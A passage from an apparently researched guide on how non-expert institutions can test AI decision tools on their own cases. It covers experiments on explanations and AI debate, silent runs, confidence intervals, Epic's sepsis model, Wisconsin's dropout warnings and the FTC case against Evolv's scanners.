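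In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which were much harder to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations and chose the right exit more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in medium-sized mazes too, so the explanation had to save more effort than they had predicted.

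How the tool presented the route also mattered. A second group received the same route in words ("left, up, right") and accepted wrong recommendations about as often as people who got no explanation. The words contained everything needed to find the mistake but were tedious to follow. A long written justification from a language model could also be tedious to check, even if every fact in it is correct.

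In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. That shows people will reject a recommendation if they can see it is wrong, but a real tool probably couldn't offer this explanation. The researchers could colour the route only because they had planted the mistakes. If a tool could detect that its route crossed a wall, it could find another route.

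The clerk's incentives may also differ from the office's. Checking takes up her time, while an error mostly harms the claimant. In another of the maze experiments, with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents for each correct answer than when they were paid one cent. Staff who are judged by how many claims they clear may therefore do little checking, however good the explanations are.

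Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried to get people to think harder, for example by making them wait before they could see the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones.

Even a very inaccurate tool can help when its answers are easy to check conclusively. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 per cent of pictures correctly and a tool that is right only 10 per cent of the time. She can always recognise the tool's right answers, so she accepts those and classifies the rest herself, which makes her right on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. This approach suits an institution that can't evaluate its tool, because the institution doesn't need to know how accurate the tool is overall.

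Few of the tools that institutions use give explanations that let a non-expert check the recommendation. To check one, the reader has to know what a correct answer looks like. Everybody knows that a route can't go through a wall, but a new clerk may not know which kinds of income a benefit rule counts. No explanation can let a judge check whether a defendant will come back to court, since that hasn't happened yet. With risk scores, an explanation can usually expose only wrong data or an obviously irrelevant factor.

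### Explanations that make people agree

An explanation that people can't check may still affect them by making the recommendation sound reasonable. Bansal and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,626 people recruited online, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from an American law school entrance test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so neither ignoring it nor always following it was a good strategy.

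On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 88 per cent. In the other two tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone.

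On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. The law questions are especially relevant to language models because their explanations were short written arguments. One of the researchers condensed the correct arguments from a test preparation book and wrote equally concise ones for the wrong answers.

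On the book reviews, however, people did about 5 per cent better with the explanation when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants also learned after each case whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and become warier. Staff who decide benefit claims or bail rarely get such quick feedback.

Participants often liked explanations that didn't help them. On the law questions, 63 per cent of those who saw one version of the written arguments rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. A manager who asks staff whether a tool's explanations are helpful could therefore get a misleading answer.

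Subject knowledge does not necessarily solve the problem. Malcom and Smith describe an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

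The researchers also showed the clinicians models that had been deliberately biased. One tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old people but is not a sign of pneumonia. Compared with using no AI, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without the heat map and by 9.1 points with it. The difference between the two could be due to chance, as the confidence interval for the heat map's effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even if the heat map did improve accuracy by 7.2 points, clinicians would still have done about four points worse than without any AI.

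These clinicians knew where pneumonia shows up on an X-ray, so they could in principle have seen that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. But as Jabbour points out, clinicians have to understand both the explanation, in this case the coloured patches, and what it implies about the model. Someone without medical training would have been less likely to notice the problem.

Heat maps may add little even when the AI's predictions help. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw highlighted regions. The additional gain from the highlighting was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having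 a low risk of bias. One of these found that one kind of explanation improved understanding, trust and satisfaction, though greater trust is an advantage only if the tool is reliable.

### The pooled evidence on explanations

The October 2026 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, appears to point the other way. It found that AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference for either explanations or confidence figures, and suggested that researchers shift their attention elsewhere. The newer analysis covers only generative AI, whose explanations may be more useful than a list of factors because they can contain a fact that the user didn't know or show the steps of a calculation.

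The researchers call the result exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons, although a *p*-value of 0.002 would still be significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. A more serious problem is that the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using stronger models or easier tasks, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these differences from that of the explanations.

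Even if explanations did cause the larger gains, that would not show that they help people reject errors. In this hypothetical office, staff working alone are right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and the explanation makes them more inclined to accept whatever the tool recommends:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80% | 90% |
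| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50% | 20% |
| Right decisions if the tool is right 90% of the time | 77% | 83% |
| Right decisions if the tool is right 60% of the time | 68% | 62% |

With the good tool, the explanation nearly doubles the gain over unaided staff, from 7 percentage points to 13, even though staff catch far fewer of the tool's errors. With the poor tool, the same explanation makes decisions worse. An office that can't evaluate its tool doesn't know which of the bottom two rows applies.

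An experiment can test whether explanations help people spot wrong recommendations only if some of its recommendations are wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct, and acknowledges this limitation. Researchers also have to show some people recommendations with explanations and others recommendations alone, then count separately how often each group accepts right and wrong ones. Bansal's and Jabbour's teams made this comparison, and neither found that explanations reliably protected people from the AI's mistakes.

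### Two AI systems on opposite sides

Most explanations support a single answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two leading answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Debate extends this idea by giving each answer its own advocate. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

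In a debate, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, are each assigned one of two possible answers to a question. In each round, they write arguments for their answers at the same time, after seeing what both wrote in earlier rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Debate is meant to make checking less work, because the opponent looks for the flaw in each argument and the judge only has to recognise it.

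Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science fiction stories. The AI systems could read the story but the judges couldn't, which made the judges non-experts. The systems debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly.

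Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. They were right 78 per cent of the time when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. After a debate, the judges' confidence was also a good guide to whether they were right. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and were right on 94 per cent of those. An institution could send cases below such a threshold to an outside expert.

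Khan and colleagues also tried making the arguments more persuasive, with language models as judges. This made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The single adviser's case for wrong answers became relatively more convincing, and nobody was there to contradict it. A language model's written reasons are also one-sided, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

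These judges lacked only the text of a story. A benefits clerk or a hospital manager may also lack the skill to follow the argument, and Khan and colleagues say that their set-up doesn't cover gaps in skill. The set-up also relied on verified quotations. Without them, the system defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story. An office that decides claims from documents could also verify quotations, but this would be much harder where the dispute is about what a patient's symptoms mean.

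The comparison with a single adviser also favors debate more than it appears to, because that adviser is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions, and no institution would knowingly buy such a tool. A more realistic alternative is to let people question a good model that gives its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared aids for human judges with this alternative in two studies and found that the aids it tested gave no overall advantage.

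Results on harder subjects have varied. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about disputed COVID-19 claims were right 70.1 per cent of the time, while language models assigned particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for supervising AI. Debate succeeded most often, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

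*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of an institution without expertise. The debates covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each human judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters had no text that the judges lacked, so any advantage came from their knowledge and how well they argued.

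The 507 human judgements came from five experiments. In the main experiment, debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which was statistically significant. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When groups of judges combined their answers by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

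The improvement from debate is less impressive when compared with the single adviser's results. The debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished only about nine points ahead of the single-adviser group. Judging from the percentages, each group appears to have had fewer than 100 people, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant.

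The researchers also had language models judge the same subjects. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 90.4 per cent afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance. On these questions, an office would have done far better to accept GPT-5.2's first answer without any explanation than to have a member of staff judge a debate. But it could have known this only by comparing the answers with the correct ones, which Carro and colleagues had prepared in advance.

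## How can an organisation without experts test a tool on its own cases?

Any office can measure how often a tool is right by running the tool on the office's own cases and checking the output against independently established answers. Most of the work is careful record-keeping, which ordinary staff can do.

Suppose a benefits office receives about 1,000 new claims a month. Some claimants have undeclared earnings, so a clerk either pays each claim straight away or first asks employers for pay records. A company offers the office a tool to flag claims with undeclared earnings, and says the tool finds 80 per cent of them.

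### What to write down first

The office should start by writing down which decision it wants the tool to improve and which results matter. Here the decision is whether to ask for pay records, and the results are how many wrong payments the office makes and how many honest claimants it keeps waiting. Otherwise, the office may measure whatever is easiest to count, as the IRS did when it counted chatbot sessions.

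Next, the office should record how its clerks do without the tool, so that it has something to compare the tool with. This also shows how common undeclared earnings are, which determines how many claims the test needs. To find 50 wrong claims, the office has to check about 1,000 if 5 per cent are wrong, and about 10,000 if 0.5 per cent are.

Before it sees any results, the office also needs to decide which ones would make it stop using the tool. Once it has signed a contract and trained its staff, it can easily explain away a disappointing figure. The managers in this example agree to drop the tool if it finds fewer wrong claims than the clerks do. They will also drop it if fewer than one flag in ten is right, because they think it unfair to delay more than nine honest people to catch one wrong claim. If the tool falls clearly short of 80 per cent, they will ask for a lower price.

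### The silent run

The tool should first run silently, producing a recommendation for every new claim without showing it to the clerks. A bad recommendation then harms nobody, and the office can compare the tool's recommendations with decisions the clerks made independently. The recommendations also can't influence the benchmark, as sepsis alerts might by prompting doctors to order tests.

Running the tool on old claims is quicker and worth trying first. But old records may contain corrections made after the clerk's decision, which would make the tool look better than it will be on new claims.

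*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent run that exposed a serious fault in a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, which the team had set aside for testing. When the team ran it silently on new patients in Toronto, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

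The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, but giving the model their ages and the affected side barely helped. The team then retrained the model and ran it silently on another group of patients, because a fix that works on the cases that revealed the fault can fail on others. The AUC in that group was about 0.91, although the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

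Few benefits offices could have traced the fault to a file format. But anyone who counted the flags would have noticed that the model flagged everybody, and could have refused to use it until the seller explained why.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found huge variation in how hospitals carry out silent runs and a lack of clear guidelines. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe a major gap in local evidence of how well medical AI performs.

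### Counting the results

The office asks employers for pay records for all 1,000 claims in the silent run, including those that neither the tool nor the clerk flagged. A member of staff then compares the records with the claims without knowing which ones were flagged, because people tend to see what they expect. At 15 minutes per claim, this takes one person about seven weeks. Other institutions can wait for later events, such as whether a patient develops sepsis, or pay outside assessors, as the researchers did to value property in Senegal.

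| | Undeclared earnings | No undeclared earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 95 | 128 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 855 | 872 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool found 33 of the 50 wrong claims, a sensitivity of 66 per cent. With only 50 wrong claims, luck could account for part of the shortfall from the seller's figure of 80 per cent, so the office should also work out a 95 per cent confidence interval. A free online calculator, given the numbers 33 and 50, puts it at about 52 to 78 per cent. The seller's figure is just outside this range, so it narrowly fails the test. A tool that really found 80 per cent of wrong claims would find 33 or fewer out of 50 in only about one test in 70. The seller's figure may still be true of the claims on which the seller tested the tool.

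The office should calculate the interval around the 66 per cent from the 50 wrong claims, because the 950 honest ones contain no information about how many wrong ones the tool finds. Using all 1,000 claims would make the interval only three points either side, which is too narrow. The office should also count each claimant once. In Kwong's first silent run, the 523 kidney images came from only 150 patients, so they contained less information than images of 523 different patients would.

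Of the 128 flags, 33 were right, or about one in four. That is well above the managers' minimum of one in ten, but clerks should know that most flags are wrong.

The office could cut the work by two-thirds if it checked all the flagged claims but only 200 of the 872 unflagged ones, chosen at random, but it would learn much less about how many wrong claims the tool missed. Suppose it finds four wrong claims among the 200. It would correctly estimate that the tool missed about 17 altogether, but from this sample alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 44. The tool's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 43 to 83 per cent, so the office could no longer reject the seller's claim.

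Finding no errors at all can also mislead. If an office checks 100 cases and every one is right, the true error rate *p* could still be about 3 per cent, because

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.03.

A tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would still make no errors in 100 checked cases about once in 20 attempts. When a check finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without an error. In the benefits office, a check of 100 unflagged claims would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding none of the 17 claims that the tool missed.

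### Epic's sepsis model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran such a test at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the scores from the first version of Epic's model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays over about ten months. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, and about 12 per cent of those alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

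The researchers also checked how much the model added to what doctors already did. It flagged only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient it might have helped. A hospital that counted only correct alerts would have credited the model with identifying 843 septic patients, most of whom doctors were already treating.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The tool was therefore useful at some hospitals and no better than chance at others, so a hospital could not rely on Michigan's result and could find out how well the tool worked there only by testing it.

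Epic released its second version in 2022. The first had used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions with a silent run, in which the four health systems switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running unseen on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

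Even the better version needed local adjustment. To find 60 per cent of septic patients, Emory's hospitals in Atlanta could set the alert threshold at 37 out of 100, but Michigan had to set it at 14. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more septic patients. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so the results do not show how well it works without that tuning.

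The history of the first version also shows why an institution should set its stopping rule in advance. According to the 2026 study, all four health systems, including Michigan's, used the first version for their alerts before they switched. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024, more than three years after the critical study. The hospital may have had good reasons for the delay, such as the lack of a better alternative. But by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and it is unlikely that all of them had tested it and found that it worked.

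A passing result also goes out of date when the seller updates the software, the cases change, or somebody starts saving files in another format. The office should repeat the silent test on a fresh sample whenever the seller releases a new version, and perhaps once a year otherwise. Between tests, a clerk can count the flags each month. If nothing has changed, the number of flags per 1,000 claims should stay between about 107 and 149 in 19 months out of 20. If there are 200 flags one month, somebody should find out why. The tool may have got worse, or more claimants may have undeclared earnings. Few institutions have published how they monitor their tools. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how healthcare organisations monitor their models or decide to retire them.

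### Comparing the tool with the staff

The silent run also shows how the tool compares with the clerks, since both judged the same claims without seeing each other's answers. Suppose the 50 wrong claims divide like this:

| | Clerk asked for pay records | Clerk paid at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged | 24 | 9 |
| Tool did not flag | 6 | 11 |

The tool found 33 of the 50 claims and the clerks found 30. The 24 that both caught and the 11 that both missed don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 15, of which the tool caught nine and the clerks caught six. Fifteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 60 per cent of the time. The tool has passed the managers' test, but the office has no good evidence that it is better than the clerks.

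The tool could still be worth having. Between them, the tool and the clerks caught 39 of the 50, more than either caught alone. If the clerks asked for pay records whenever the tool flagged a claim or they had doubts themselves, they would catch all 39, but they would also delay more honest claimants. The silent run can't show whether clerks who see the flags would come close to 39, because it didn't test how they respond to them.

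### Showing the tool to staff for half of the cases

To find out whether the tool improves decisions, the office should show its recommendations for a random half of claims and hide them for the rest. It can use a spreadsheet to select the claims. If clerks chose when to use the tool, they might use it mainly on difficult claims, and it would seem to cause mistakes that are common on those claims anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this method works even where the law requires a person to make the final decision, as in the Wisconsin bail trial.

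The office has to include every claim when it compares the two halves, even those where the clerk ignored the recommendation. Clerks probably ignore the tool more often on some kinds of claim than on others, so leaving out the claims where they ignored it would give the two halves different mixes of claims.

A trial like this may need far more cases than the silent run. The clerks currently let through 20 wrong claims per 1,000. If the tool would reduce that to 15, the office would need about 10,800 claims in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly two years of claims, and checking all their pay records would take one person about three years.

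The trial can be much smaller if it covers only the claims that the tool flags. The tool can still run silently on every claim, while the office shows clerks a random half of the flags and hides the other half. Without help, the clerks let through nine wrong claims among 128 flagged ones. If seeing the flag reduces that to four, the improvement is the same five claims per 1,000, but the office needs only about 980 flagged claims, or eight months' worth, to detect it. But clerks may treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear and become careless. To detect that, the office would also have to check a random sample of unflagged claims before and during the trial.

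Some institutions can't randomise. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for British police forces, suggests comparing two groups before and after one of them adopts the tool. If wrong payments fall by eight per 1,000 in the office that adopts the tool and by five per 1,000 in a similar office that doesn't, the tool's estimated effect is a fall of three per 1,000. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because something else may have changed in one office but not the other over the same period. The guidance also advises forces to find out whether staff simply accept the tool's output, so that they can tell whether poor results come from the tool or from how staff use it.

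The seller or a regulator may not have already done this testing. Researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's schools used a tool that passed the test of accuracy, but nobody can say whether it helped pupils. From 2012 the state's education department scored pupils in the years before high school on their chance of graduating on time, and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of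 moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The scores underestimated everyone's chances but ranked pupils in roughly the right order, with an AUC of 0.80.

The researchers estimated the effect of the warnings by comparing pupils just either side of the cut-off between the labels. Pupils who scored just below about 75.5 out of 100 usually got the high-risk label, and those just above it got the moderate label. These pupils are otherwise nearly identical, so any jump in graduation there should come from the label and whatever the school did about it. Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 points less likely to nearly 12 points more likely.

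The data are compatible with both no effect and an improvement of five points, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the tool is useless. Five points would be a large improvement, about the difference between a Wisconsin school in the 35th percentile for graduation and one in the 85th. The estimate is imprecise despite nearly a decade of records because fewer than 1,900 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to be informative.

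The state would have got a much clearer answer by hiding the label for a random half of one year's high-risk pupils. Each school year has about 65,000 pupils, and 11 per cent of them get the high-risk label, so the margin of error would have been about 2 points either way instead of 7. Nobody knew whether the warnings helped, so hiding them would not have denied pupils a known benefit, and the state could have shown every label the following year.

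The state also kept too few records to learn why the warnings might have failed. It published a guide and offered training, but let schools decide what to do for a pupil at risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. If a school had no tutors or counsellors to spare, even a perfect prediction couldn't have helped, and the state can't tell from the data whether the problem was a lack of staff or a bad tool.

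Before building the system, the state would also have done well to compare it with a simpler method. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing pupils by facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, would have targeted help just as well as the individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and an administrator could have found those schools from a list of graduation rates.

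The scores also ranked pupils from different groups in the wrong order. Among pupils with a real 80 per cent chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of about 35 and others about 60. A school that helped those with the lowest scores first would have reached the white pupils sooner, although both groups needed help equally. The office in the benefits example should therefore count its results separately for the main groups of claimants, even though the numbers in each will be small.

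In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores, telling schools it wanted to explore tools that met their current needs. It did not mention the research in its letter. In August 2026 the department's web page, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, still listed the system's future as under evaluation.

### Late outcomes and missing answers

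Wisconsin had to wait at least four years to learn whether a pupil graduated, by which time the model and the schools had changed. The best partial remedy is to measure an earlier outcome that usually goes with the late one, as *AI as an intervention* recommends for silent runs in hospitals. A school could track attendance, for example. But the earlier outcome may improve without the later one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, where chronic absence fell slightly within a year but suspensions and low grades did not change measurably.

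When an outcome is rare, organisations can pool their cases to get enough for a test. Ten small hospitals that each see five cases of sepsis a month can together collect 50 in a month. They have to use the same definition of sepsis and keep each hospital's figures separate, because a good average can hide a hospital where the tool fails.

Selective labels are a different problem because waiting doesn't solve it. If a lender's staff refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, the lender never learns whether those 300 would have repaid, so the tool's accuracy across all 1,000 is uncertain by 30 percentage points. Where a mistake does little harm, the institution can decide a small random share of these cases the other way and see what happens. A lender can make some small loans that it would normally refuse, and a tax agency can audit some returns that look innocent. Where a mistake could kill someone,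 it is safer to show staff the tool's recommendations in a random half of cases. This reveals whether staff make fewer mistakes with the tool, but not how many they make.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about when a patient has sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. An institution can score the tool against each definition. If the tool passes on both or fails on both, the dispute doesn't affect whether to buy it.

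Two people can separately judge the same sample of written output, such as summaries of patients' records, and then compare their answers. They should focus on the cases that at least one of them marked wrong, because overall agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Two people who each marked a random 5 per cent of summaries wrong would still agree on about 90 per cent of them. It also helps to ask a narrower question. Doctors may never agree on what makes a good summary, but they will agree that it mustn't omit a penicillin allergy, and anyone who can read the record can count such omissions.

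### When staff change as they learn the tool

A trial can also give misleading results because people behave differently after months with a tool. Some come to trust it too much, some stop reading its alerts, and some learn when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that assist people and found that only 51 addressed this.

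Their definitions are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the clerks find these shares of wrong claims:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who has never used it | 60% | 70% |
| Clerk who has used it for months | 55% | 64% |

The immediate effect of the tool is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points. The habituation effect, the change as clerks get used to the tool, is 64 − 70 = −6 points. The sum, 10 − 6 = 4 points, is the effect of adopting the tool for good, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect. They also define a skilling effect, the change in what clerks can do without the tool after they have used it. Here it is 55 − 60 = −5 points, as if the clerks had lost some skill.

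A trial that gives clerks the tool for a random half of claims would overstate the gain if it ran for months. By the end, all the clerks would be experienced users, and using the tool would have made them worse at working without it. The trial would then compare 64 per cent with the tool to 55 per cent without it and show a gain of 9 points, more than twice the real one.

Wang and Baiocchi's remedy is to randomise staff instead of cases. Some staff use the tool throughout, some never use it, some start using it on staggered dates, and some stop the same way. This separates the four effects but gives less precise results. In an office with ten clerks, one unusually good or bad clerk could change the result. A small office will probably do better to randomise claims, keep the trial short, and have two or three randomly chosen clerks work without the tool throughout. If the other clerks' results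 on unaided claims fall behind those of the clerks who never use the tool, the office should trust the trial less.

### How much of this needs a statistician?

Ordinary staff can do most of the procedure. The times below are rough estimates for an office that starts from nothing:

| Step | Statistician's time |
|---|---|
| Write down the decision, the outcome and the stopping rule | None |
| Decide how many cases to check and how to choose them | Half a day |
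| Run the tool silently and collect the right answers | None |
| Count the results and find the confidence interval | None, with an online calculator |
| Compare the tool with staff on the same cases | One or two hours |
| Show recommendations for a random half | Two days to plan, three to analyse |
| Randomise staff, or deal with selective labels | Several weeks, from a specialist |
| Count flags each month | An hour to set the limits |

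The silent run therefore takes less than a day of expert help and many weeks of clerical work. The seller or the office's IT staff also have to set the tool to record its recommendations without displaying them, and the office should require this in the contract.

Some institutions can get this help without hiring anyone. The College of Policing has a panel that advises British forces on designing trials, and it suggests approaching a local university. An office that can afford only one day of a statistician's time should use it before the silent run begins. Someone can redo a bad calculation later from the same records, but if the office checked only the claims the tool flagged, no calculation will show how many wrong claims the tool missed.

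## Can an outside party do the checking?

To test a tool on its own cases, an office needs about a day of a statistician's help and weeks of clerical work, and many institutions won't commit that much time. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in 2024 that he didn't know of a single American health system able to do the validation that AI needs (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). However, he had been writing about continuous monitoring, which takes more work than one silent run.

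An institution in this position can try to borrow someone else's competence. The possible checkers differ in what they can see and in who pays them:

| Who checks | What they can observe | Who pays | Does the result carry over to the buyer's cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | The tool's inner workings and results from other customers | The buyer, through the price | Only if the test cases resemble the buyer's |
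| A seller paid by results | Whatever the contract says to count | The buyer | Yes, if someone counts on the buyer's cases |
| A hired auditor | What the buyer and seller hand over | Usually the organisation under audit | Only if the auditor uses the buyer's data |
| A shared testing service | Pooled cases from several institutions | Members, sellers or donors | Partly |
| A regulator | Records it can demand by law | Taxpayers or industry fees | Seldom |

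### The seller's own tests

The seller knows the most about a tool but also decides which results to publish. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising in the United States, accused Evolv Technologies of misleading schools about its AI weapon scanners. This was the FTC's sixth case in a campaign against deceptive claims about AI, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024).

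More than 800 schools in 40 states had Evolv's scanners. The company had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in several schools but flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 they reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. According to the digital rights group EFF, the complaint also states that the scanners detect only metal, so calling them "weapons detection" was "solely a marketing distinction".

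Evolv settled, so these allegations never went to trial. The FTC's summary also doesn't specify what the 50 per cent is a percentage of. If half of all pupils set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to stop 500 pupils every morning, but if half of the alarms were false, it might have to stop only a handful.

Before signing, a school could have checked the main claim without an expert by having a staff member carry a few knives and laptops past the scanner and counting the alarms. The right answers in such a test are known in advance, which is rarely true in detecting sepsis or tax evasion.

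The FTC's proposed order let some schools cancel contracts for Evolv scanners that they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it came at least 17 months after they signed. Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that many customers stayed with the company afterwards and described high satisfaction and successful detections. Those detections may well be real benefits, but satisfied customers are weak evidence that the scanners work, because a school sees the weapons a scanner finds and usually learns nothing about those it misses.

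Even an honest seller's results may not apply to a particular buyer. A rural health researcher told KFF Health News that developers usually test medical AI at large academic hospitals and train it on urban patients. KFF Health News also cites a count of only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare between 2010 and April 2025. In a February 2026 response to a federal consultation, the National Rural Health Association asked the US government to make sellers validate their tools on representative rural patients, because rural facilities often lack the expertise to evaluate sellers' claims (NRHA, 2026). That would make sellers' figures more relevant to small hospitals, though rural hospitals also differ from one another.

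### Paying for results

A buyer can instead make the seller bear some of the cost of a bad tool. Suppose the benefits office from the previous section pays $100 for each correct flag. In its silent run, the tool flagged 128 of 1,000 claims and 33 of those flags were correct, so the seller would earn $3,300. But the seller could earn $5,000 by flagging every claim, since that would catch all 50 wrong claims.

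The office therefore has to charge for false flags as well. Let *F* be the payment for a right flag, *C* the charge for a false one, and *p* the probability that a claim has undeclared earnings. The seller gains by flagging the claim only if

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The managers were willing to delay up to nine honest people to catch one wrong claim, so the seller should break even at *p* = 0.1. That makes *C* one-ninth of *F*, or about $11. The seller would then earn 33 × $100 − 95 × $11 = $2,255 from the tool as it is, but would lose $5,450 if it flagged everyone.

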